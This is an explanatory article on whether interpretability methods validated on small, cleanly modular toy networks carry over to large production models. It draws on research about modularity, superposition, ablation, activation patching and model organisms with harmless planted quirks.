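# Do interpretability methods that work on modular toy networks also work on large production models?

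## What do "modular", "entangled" and "transfer" mean here?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Engineers choose its general shape and a training procedure, which then sets the numbers inside the network. A large language model has billions of these numbers. Reading a network's numbers does not show how it reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find this out by studying what the parts of a trained network compute.

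Many of the clearest results in interpretability come from toy networks, which are small networks that researchers train on a simple, fully specified task so that they can check how the network works. Production models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are far larger, and nobody can fully specify what they do. They may also be organised differently. If the computation in a toy network falls into separate parts, a method that looks for separate parts will do well there, but it may do badly on a model whose parts each serve many purposes. Whether this is the case depends partly on what "separate" means, and researchers use the word in more than one sense.

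### Neurons, features and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the activations vary with the input.

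Transformers, the design behind modern language models, add a shared channel. A transformer turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and every layer reads that list and adds its own output to it. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, its state after two layers is

h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

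Here h₀ is the initial list. Each Attn term comes from an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and each MLP term comes from a block of ordinary neurons. The attention modules and MLP blocks all write to the same list.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". It often corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation. The weighted sum of the activations shows how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causal, meaning that turning it up or down changes the associated behaviour.

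Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, such as cats and car bonnets. This makes them harder to interpret than neurons that each stand for one feature. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In an entangled network, the same neurons and weights serve many functions, so changing one function disturbs others. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper traces the use of "entangled" in deep learning to a 2012 paper by Bengio and colleagues.

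### One formula, two solutions

A small example makes the contrast concrete. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained a network to compute

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

This is a composite function, one built from simpler functions. Call the first square a, the second square b, and their sum I.

In a modular solution, one group of neurons receives only x₁ and x₂ and computes a. Another group receives only x₃ and x₄ and computes b. A later neuron adds a and b to get I, and the last layers take the square root. Anyone could swap the square root for a logarithm by replacing only the last layers. The network that Liu and colleagues trained came close to this. In one of its layers, only one neuron remained active, and its activation closely tracked I. They had encouraged this structure, though, by giving each neuron a position in space and penalizing long connections during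 training.

In an entangled solution, every neuron receives all four inputs and contributes a small bump or slope to the final surface. The output can be just as accurate, but no neuron or group of neurons holds a, b or I, and trying to correct how the network handles x₁ and x₂ would spoil how it handles x₃ and x₄.

### Testing an explanation

Researchers can rarely see the answer this plainly, so they intervene on the network. One way is ablation, which means removing a part or fixing its value to see how the output changes. For example, when the modular solution gets the inputs 5, 0, 12 and 0, a is 25, b is 144 and the output is 13. Setting the group for a to zero changes the output to 12, so the group matters on this input.

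Activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the network into another, is more specific. Suppose a second run has x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 0, so a is 81. Copying that group's activations from the second run into the first should raise the output from 13 to 15, the square root of 81 + 144. If it does, that is good evidence that the group carries (x₁ − x₂)² and that the later layers use it as the explanation predicts. A practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), recommends patching over ablation in most situations.

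The guide also warns that the direction of the copy matters. Copying a value from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs that value. The two tests can give very different results when a network has backups. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) works through a case in which patching any one of several components flips the output, because each carries enough signal alone, but ablating any one of them does not. A researcher who ran only the ablations would conclude that none of the components mattered.

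Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the network computes its output, and not only the output itself. For example, a network could compute the distance formula by multiplying out the squares and calculating x₁², x₂², −2x₁x₂ and the other terms one by one. The explanation "It squares two differences and adds them" would then predict every output correctly but still be wrong about the network, because no part of the network holds (x₁ − x₂)². A reader commenting under Casper's post quotes Geiger, Icard and Potts, who say that the causal effects of the explanation's parts should summarise those of the network's parts.

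This is harder to measure than to define. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work which found that seemingly trivial changes in procedure can shift ablation-based scores considerably. A faithfulness score therefore reflects the researcher's choices as well as the network.

### Structural and functional modularity

A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular if a researcher can ablate parts of it without harming the functions that other parts perform. A network that is modular in one sense may not be modular in the other.

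Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the assumption on a network made of two modules of 25 neurons. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The task required each to recognise its own digit, and beyond that the modules needed to share roughly one bit: whether the two digits were both odd or both even, or one of each. The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were active. For this design the standard measure of structural modularity is

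Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections at all. Above 0.4, a level that researchers usually count as very modular, the modules still specialised only weakly on all three measures that Béna and Goodman used, one of which was ablation. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. The arithmetic makes this less surprising. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 70 of the 625 possible connections, which leaves room for far more than one bit to cross.

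Visible separation can mislead in another way, because parts with separate wiring may contribute to the same answer. Liu and colleagues also trained a network on addition modulo 59 (addition that wraps round to zero at 59, as a clock does at 12). It developed three branches, visible in a drawing of its connections. Disabling one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the branch. All three contributed to the answer, in a way that they compare to majority voting.

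The reverse case, separate functions without separate neurons, needs a little algebra. Suppose that a layer in the distance network has two activations, and that training has set them to

- 0.8a + 0.6b
- 0.6a − 0.8b

Each neuron depends on all four inputs, and zeroing either one corrupts both a and b, so the layer is entangled by any neuron-by-neuron test. Yet 0.8 times the first neuron plus 0.6 times the second is exactly a, and removing that combination leaves b intact. The two functions are separate, but along directions rotated away from the neurons. We should expect such rotations in the residual stream because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out individual coordinates.

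Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in trained networks. They took recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) that had learned eleven tasks from cognitive science, and chose two tasks with nothing in common. They then tested for a double dissociation, in which ablating one part damages the first task and spares the second, and ablating another part does the opposite. In networks with the tanh activation curve, the best-suited individual neurons scored 0.00. Allowing a rotation raised the score to 0.37, and allowing a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. Searching over so many possible maps could find separations that are accidents of the data, but they ran their ablations on held-out data, which makes that less likely. With a different activation curve, softplus, the individual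 neurons already scored 0.59. So a network that fails a test on its neurons may still be modular, and the failure may partly depend on the choice of activation curve.

A module can also be a set of individual weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a fully connected network on five arithmetic rules at once, with a penalty that favours few connections. They disabled each weight in turn to see which rules it affected, then kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule. The reduced network kept much of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others, although the original network had no built-in module boundaries. This shows that the chosen weights are largely sufficient for their rule, but not that removing them would spare the other four. Many weights in the early layers served several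 rules.

The functional sense matters more for explanation, because we divide a network to study one part while ignoring the rest. Strict structural boundaries may even be the wrong thing to look for, because distinct functions often have to share information (*Clustering units in neural networks*, 2022).

### Three claims about transfer

"It transfers to large models" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

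The claim may be that the **algorithm** transfers. For example, researchers might find that a toy network adds numbers by a certain procedure, then find the same procedure in a language model. That would be a discovery about what networks tend to learn, but it would not show that the original method could have found the procedure in the larger model unaided, because the search is much easier when researchers already know what to look for.

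Transfer may instead concern the **method**, meaning that a technique that describes a toy network faithfully also describes a production model faithfully, whatever algorithm that model uses. Most people who build interpretability tools hope for this, but it is difficult to check because nobody has the true answer for a production model to compare with.

Transfer is therefore a claim about evidence. It means that passing a test where the ground truth is known, because the researcher built or specified the true structure, is a reason to trust the method where the ground truth is unknown. Toy networks provide such tests, and so do "model organisms", which are language models that researchers train to show some odd behaviour so that they can see whether a method detects it.

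Recent results on model organisms cast doubt on this last claim. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 model organisms from two small language models. The planted quirks were harmless, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The team tuned seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the results of four interpretability methods still varied greatly with the training method. Blending the quirk into the model's ordinary training often made it harder to detect than the usual procedure, which trains a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, likewise found that the training's side effects on a model's general abilities predicted how well methods recovered the planted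 behaviour. The test cases in both papers were language models, which are much closer to production models than toy networks are. Knowing what was planted in a network is evidently not enough to make it a good test case, because the results also depend on how the behaviour was planted.

### The dispute over toy problems

Casper argues that toy tasks are easier in kind, not just smaller. To explain a network mechanistically, someone has to propose a program that describes what it does. Casper likens this to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification, which is notoriously hard to scale. A toy task avoids this difficulty because a person can easily write the program, but people use neural networks precisely for problems where they can't. Casper also objects that, by 2023, six years of research on circuits (the subsets of a network's parts that carry out particular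 behaviours) had shown no clear trend towards tools that could compete in engineering.

A commenter replied that science is full of toy problems whose solutions led to theories that worked on real ones. Casper agreed, and in an interview with AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, he also granted that engineers benefit from theoretical and exploratory work. So the disagreement is about whether this particular toy work will lead to anything larger.

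In 2023, Casper thought that automating the proposal of explanations was the field's only real hope of practical relevance. Researchers now give that job to AI agents. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests an agent that receives a circuit and must explain its components. But the tests rely mostly on partly artificial circuits, which the paper describes as smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many in naturally trained models, so Casper's point about difficulty still stands. Researchers have made more progress on scale. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 features were being extracted from models with billions of parameters. Feature extraction is therefore no longer limited to toy models, though it is not yet competitive as an engineering tool.

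The best argument for toy problems is that their answers are known. Liu and colleagues call algorithmic tasks ideal for benchmarking interpretability methods because mathematicians understand them so well. Béna and Goodman argue more modestly that full control over a small network lets researchers discard measures that fail even there. This more modest claim seems right, since there is no reason to trust a method on a language model if it cannot find the two squares in the distance formula. Critics reply that success is much weaker evidence than failure, because a method may pass only because the toy network was tidy. The model-organism results partly support this objection.

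Some of the field's leading researchers have shifted towards the critics' priorities. Neel Nanda, who helped reverse-engineer the best-known toy network for modular addition, describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team replaced ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal with measurable tasks on current models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which defends the field, also urges researchers to work on problems that matter, not only on toy ones in the hope that someone else will find a serious use for them.

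## Do small networks split a composite task into parts on their own?

Liu and colleagues trained the distance network described above to be modular, and the result was nearly so. Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct outputs. If small networks separate their computations only when training also encourages it, a method's success on modular toy networks is weak evidence even about other small networks, let alone production models.

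### Training a network to be modular

Liu and colleagues call their method brain-inspired modular training, because long connections in a brain take up space and energy. They give every neuron a position in a plane, with the layers stacked one above another, and train the network to minimise

loss = prediction error + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ g|b|)

The first sum runs over the connections, where w is a connection's weight and d is its length. The second runs over the neurons, where b is the bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its total) and g is the gap between layers. The number λ sets how heavily wiring is penalized relative to errors. In the experiments with formulas, the penalty for a connection straight up to the next layer was 0.1 per unit of weight, while the penalty for one across the whole width of a layer was at least twenty times as large. Without the penalty for sideways distance, this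 would be an ordinary sparsity penalty, which favours few connections wherever they run.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it can get stuck with two strongly connected neurons at opposite ends of their layers. Every 200 steps, the procedure therefore picks the most strongly connected neurons in each layer. For each one, it makes whichever swap within the layer most reduces the wiring penalty. The neurons keep their connections when they move, so a swap changes the layout without affecting the network's outputs.

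To test which parts of the method mattered, Liu and colleagues trained networks to produce two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. A modular solution would compute the two products separately, then add them for one output and subtract them for the other. Plain training produced no visible modules. An ordinary sparsity penalty reduced the number of connections, but the network was still "neither modular nor optimally sparse". Adding either the distance penalty or the swaps made the network easier to interpret, but only adding both produced the simplest circuit, with two clearly parallel modules.

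They then used the full method on three kinds of formula:

| Structure | Outputs | Error, plain training | Error, modular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Shared features | x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Compositional | √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |

In each case the trained network's structure matched the formula. The first network split into two unconnected networks. The second had a layer with only three active neurons, one for each square, which the outputs shared. The third, the distance network, had a single neuron for the sum of squares.

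The error rose on all three formulas, by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11. Liu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, and in absolute terms it is. The typical error on the distance formula went from about 0.01 to 0.04, on outputs that range up to 2.8. But the plainly trained networks were more accurate, so training for accuracy alone would not favor the tidy solutions.

Even this method did not always produce one module for each part of the task. In the network for addition modulo 59, each of the three branches seems to help select the whole answer, and none performs a separate step of the calculation. The arrangement also varied between training runs. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights changed the later layers considerably, although the branches mostly stayed in place. In a small transformer that had to infer a multiplier from one example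 and apply it to a new input, several neurons carried information about the multiplier, but none determined it alone.

All of this concerns modules that are visible in a drawing of neurons and connections. A plainly trained network could have modules along directions that don't align with individual neurons, and a drawing would not show them.

### How clustered are ordinary networks?

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, replaced the drawing with a measurement. Their algorithm divides a network's neurons into k groups and scores the division by its n-cut:

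n-cut = Σ (connection weight leaving the group) / (total connection weight of the group's neurons)

The sum runs over the groups, and the sign of a weight does not matter. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary, so a lower figure means the groups are more separate. Some clustering will appear by chance in any network whose weights are uneven. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer.

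They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then pruned them by deleting weak connections until 90% of the weights were gone. With ten groups, about 71% of a group's connection weight left the group, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, the share leaving the group fell from 71% to 67%. Each of these networks was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled copies, so the effect is real but small. With two groups instead of ten, no network was significantly more clustered than its copies. In smaller networks that they did not prune, the difference nearly disappeared, at 83.5% against 83.6%.

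In one of their experiments, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to report their sum modulo 10. A network could use separate sets of neurons to read the two digits and combine the results only at the end. Comparison networks saw two digits of the same class and only had to name that class. The networks that added were more clustered than the comparison networks when each was measured relative to its shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. A task that divides into parts therefore pushes a network towards separate groups of neurons, but only weakly.

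The result also did not weaken steadily as networks got larger. Six standard image classifiers, all far larger than the digit networks, were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on small photographs usually was not, unless Filan and colleagues used both pruning and dropout.

The n-cut depends only on the weights, so none of this shows what the groups do. In Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, modules with separate wiring can still share functions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treated a low n-cut as modularity. The same researchers' 2021 paper more cautiously calls it clusterability and says that it gives "hope that networks are also in some sense modular".

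### Specialised weights and duplicated functions

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used masks to find which weights perform which function. A mask marks each weight as kept or removed. They trained a network on a whole task, froze it, and then searched for a small set of weights that could still perform one part of the task. Each weight starts with a 90% probability of being kept. The search lowers this probability for weights that the part does not need, and the final mask keeps the weights still above 50%. Inverting the mask removes those weights instead, which tests whether the network needs them.

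They looked for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where a function uses the same weights wherever it comes up.

To test for specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to select the operation. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, which should encourage sharing. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the middle layers than in the first and last. The researchers read this as some tendency to specialise, perhaps too weak to prevent interference between the two operations.

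To test whether networks reuse parts, the experimenters had them compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They presented one pair at a time so that a single adder could serve both. They then removed the weights that the first pair needed. In an ordinary layered network, accuracy on the first pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, the figures were 4% and 96%, so both networks had learned addition separately for each pair.

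Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network must bring each pair to it in the same format and then send each answer to the right output. In an ordinary network, the same weights both carry and transform the data, and training seldom finds weights that carry it unchanged.

The same problem appeared in a task with more structure. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, then fitted a mask using examples that included combinations with other verbs but showed "jump" only by itself. These examples contain all the rules, so if a network applied general rules, the mask should have kept every weight it needed. But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", because the original networks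 had used some weights only for those combinations.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a similar technique in *Break It Down* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their networks were given four images and had to pick the odd one out. In one version, three images showed a shape both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task with one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or with a single template for the combination. Other versions involved the number of shapes, or grammatical agreement in sentences. They tested two standard image networks and BERT-Small, a language model with four hidden layers, all much larger than the toy networks above.

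After training a model on the full rule, Lepori and colleagues fitted a mask for "inside" alone. They tested the masked network on two sets of problems. The odd image broke only the "inside" condition in the first set and only the "touching" condition in the second. If the model has separate detectors, the masked network should do better on the first set, and removing the same weights from the full model should leave a network that does better on the second.

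The results mostly followed this pattern, though not for every function. When the rule combined number and contact, one of the image networks seemed to use a small, separable set of weights to detect contact, but its handling of number was more diffuse. Choosing which weights a mask deletes is also a kind of training, so the mask can create a function that the original network never used. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by fitting masks to networks with random weights. The trained network's results differed significantly from the random network's in all but three cases, one of which was number.

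The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that different functions tend to occupy different weights. Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a network reuses the same weights each time it performs the same function, and their networks did not. Lepori and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that the SCAN experiment masked the network by type of example and never searched for a general "repeat" function, so it could have missed one. This objection to the SCAN result is fair, but it does not apply to the double-addition experiment, where removing one adder left the other almost intact.

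The lack of reuse matters as much for interpretability as the specialisation does. A researcher who finds the weights that add a and b has correctly explained one calculation, but might easily assume the explanation covers every addition in the network. Seeing a + b fail after ablating those weights would not reveal the mistake. Both techniques also require the researcher to name the function in advance, which is easy for "touching" but much harder for the functions in a production model.

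### Two networks that draw the same skull

The mask experiments compare parts of one network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that do the same thing but were produced in different ways.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image was the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and wiring of their networks to produce the next generation. One line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues copied its layout, gave the copy new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. This second network draws practically the same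 skull.

The only inputs are positions in the image, so any neuron's activations also form a picture, which shows everything the neuron does. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opened the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Changing single weights in the gradient-trained network only distorted the image.

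Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces (fracture), and changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent (entanglement). They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models with excellent outputs. The duplicated adders that Csordás and colleagues found are an example of fracture but not of entanglement, since removing one barely harmed the other.

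The recurrent networks in Saha and colleagues' study looked orderly after a rotation, but a simple rotation is unlikely to do the same for the trained skull network. Kumar and colleagues tried an alternative set of directions, and also changed many weights at once along random directions. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not. These tests do not exclude every possible change of coordinates.

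Other objections concern how far the comparison generalises:

- A single image is a tiny task. A network that only ever has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing symmetry as such. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a more unified network, and they did not test this.
- People guided the evolution. They tended to choose images with regular structure and interesting variations, so the evolved networks may owe their order to human taste. The paper cites earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, aimed at a fixed target image without human choices, produced more bloated networks. That suggests that the fixed target is at least part of the problem, and that gradient descent is not solely to blame.
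- The networks were simple layered ones, and the paper's own tests of language models looked only at behaviour. GPT-3, for example, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence of separate procedures for adding. It could equally be a single procedure that received worse inputs for animals. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, which is compatible with either account.

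### Can gradient descent find the tidy solution?

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Picbreeder wiring caused the orderly structure. The researchers kept the pattern of connections, randomised the weights and retrained by gradient descent. Some symmetric intermediate features appeared, but the result was fragile and never matched the original.

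Do and colleagues also tried starting from dense networks and repeatedly removing neurons whose activations nearly duplicated those of another neuron in the same layer. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer features. To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights that pass. At the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test images, while removing duplicates scored above zero. The score is rough, since a weight that does almost nothing would also pass. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed from image to image. When they trained one network on three images at once, the clean features disappeared, which is a bad sign for larger models because they have to do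 far more than three things.

Whether untidy internals cause any harm is a separate matter, and two of the original paper's authors took it up in a follow-up. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked at what happens when a trained network learns something new. Their simplest case was the function y = |x|. A network can compute it as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

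with one ReLU neuron for each side of zero. Once the network has added the two together, every later weight affects both sides equally. Lehman and Stanley built such networks by hand and compared them with networks that had learned the function by gradient descent. They then trained both kinds on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back twenty times, and measured the error on negative inputs.

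The hand-built networks forgot much less than the trained networks as long as the slope changed in small steps, but they forgot more when the new target was a sawtooth, which does not fit their symmetric design. The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than gradient-trained networks when the new image was a natural variation, such as a skull with its mouth open, but both kinds forgot badly when the new image had an X painted on one side.

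Most of these variations came from adjusting a single weight in the evolved networks, which gives those networks an advantage, so Lehman and Stanley added targets from an image-editing program. The evolved networks still forgot less, although not every such target worked equally well. In a more convincing check that used only gradient-trained networks, rewarding left–right symmetry inside the network during its initial training reduced later forgetting by 47% on a butterfly image, and rewarding symmetry about the wrong axis made forgetting worse. So internal organisation can affect later learning even when the outputs start out the same. The experiments used very small tasks and don't show how common fractured representations are in language models.

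Small networks partly split composite tasks on their own. Ordinary training tends to put different functions in different weights, but the clean divisions that make some toy networks easy to explain came mostly from something beyond ordinary training, such as a penalty on long connections or people choosing which images to breed. Anyone who tests an interpretability method on one of these cleanly divided networks should also test it on a network that learned the same task by ordinary training.

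## What makes a network keep computations apart or mix them?

Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, so how much a network mixes its computations should depend on whether mixing helps. Mixing helps most when the network has more features to represent than dimensions and each feature is rare. Other conditions discourage mixing, including some kinds of noise and some penalties on the weights. Toy networks and production models differ in nearly all of these conditions.

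### When two features should share a dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that has to squeeze n features through m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the values of the features, and the matrix W turns them into the hidden activations h. The transpose Wᵀ, plus the biases b, turns h back into an estimate x′. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Unless two directions are at right angles, each feature causes an error in reading the other, called interference.

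Elhage and colleagues varied two properties of the features, sparsity and importance. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent (zero) on a given input. Importance is the factor that multiplies a feature's squared error in the training loss.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension, and needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose the two weights are +1 and −1 and the biases are zero. Then

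h = x₁ − x₂, x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which are both correct. If only x₂ is present, h is negative and the outputs are again correct. When both are present, the outputs are wrong. With x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two input values.

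Now suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when present is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The square of the smaller of two such values averages 1/6. Sharing produces two squared errors of that average size when both features are present, which happens with probability p², and none otherwise, so the expected loss from sharing is p²/3.

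The network could instead give the whole dimension to one feature and always output the mean, p/2, for the other. The first feature then has no error, and the loss on the second is its variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0008 with sharing and about 0.016 with a dedicated dimension, or about 19 times as high.

The ReLU is essential to this. Without it, a feature that appears alone would produce a negative reading of the other, and the loss from sharing would be 2p/3, more than twice the loss with a dedicated dimension. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

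Importance shifts the threshold. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, where I is at most 1, sharing wins when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

At p = 0.05, it is better to share the dimension with a second feature if that feature is more than about 1/37 as important as the first, and to drop it otherwise. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks and found sharp transitions between these outcomes, much as the calculation predicts. But the calculation compares only a few candidate solutions. An exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the version without biases, described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), revealed a further regime in which two common and important features point the same way.

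The same survey describes a different toy model, with a quadratic activation function, for which Scherlis and colleagues found that sharing a dimension can be optimal only for features whose kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square, and it is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is present with probability p and, when present, spread evenly between −1 and 1, kurtosis exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. This is close to the 4/7 above, so rarity matters in both models.

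### More features, more interference

With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors, total at least n(n − m)/m. For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 7.5, which a regular pentagon achieves. Elhage and colleagues found pentagons in their trained networks, along with opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, although they suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to their toy model.

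Accuracy depends on how many features are present at once. For example, three features can be represented in a plane with their directions 120° apart. When only one is present, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the network recovers that feature exactly. But when all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, the same as when none is present, so no method can distinguish these two cases from h.

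How a network arranges features also depends on which ones occur together. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, while features that usually occurred together tended to take directions at right angles if there were enough dimensions. This may be why a polysemantic neuron often responds to unrelated things, since unrelated features seldom need to be read at the same time.

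Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has room to give each feature its own neuron. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which this happened because random starting weights, regularisation and noise placed several features on one neuron early in training, and further training reinforced the overlap. Adding neurons therefore might not make a network easy to interpret.

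### Computing more functions than there are neurons

The network described so far only stored features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), giving each feature its own neurons would take two per feature, so the network could handle only 20. When the features were sparse enough, it handled more than 20 by sharing neurons between features. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve one feature each, while others served many.

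In one arrangement they found, a neuron receives feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and passes its activation to outputs 1 and 2 with weights ½ and 2. When feature 1 is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so output 1 is correct but output 2 receives 4 when it should receive 0. When feature 2 is −1, output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives ¼ when it should receive 0. Nearly all of the interference falls on output 2. Another neuron pushes output 2 far below zero whenever feature 1 would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero. Someone who studied only the first neuron would wrongly conclude that feature 1 strongly drives output 2 in the full network.

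Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out the limits of such sharing. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of m features, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the AND is 1 only if both features are 1. The obvious solution uses a separate neuron for each pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

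Their solution gives each neuron a random subset of the features. Suppose one neuron receives features 3, 8, 15 and 21, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. It is active only if at least two of the four are present. To read the AND of features 3 and 8, the next step averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are present, all of those neurons are active. If only feature 3 is present, a neuron is active only when another member of its subset is also present. With sparse inputs and random subsets, this is rare enough for the average to stay near zero.

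The number of neurons then grows only as about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also proved that all the ANDs can already be read off from sufficiently wide layers with random weights, which makes it more plausible that training could arrive at something similar. Such a layer computes "3 and 8" only as an average over many neurons, and ablating any one of them slightly damages many functions.

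### What the bounds say

These results count neurons but not the weights that read each AND. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a stricter case, in which the outputs must also be in superposition so that another layer can use them. They prove a minimum layer size by counting the weight settings needed. A network design that can perform many different tasks needs a different setting of its weights for each. There are m! ways to reorder m features, and specifying one takes roughly m log m bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of m log m.

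So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons, that is very roughly ten million, if the constant factors are close to one. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit for pairwise ANDs. Hänni and colleagues' construction lets deep networks of width d emulate circuits of width about d^1.5, which is less than the limit allows. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this lower figure to how much error the construction's correction layers can provably tolerate.

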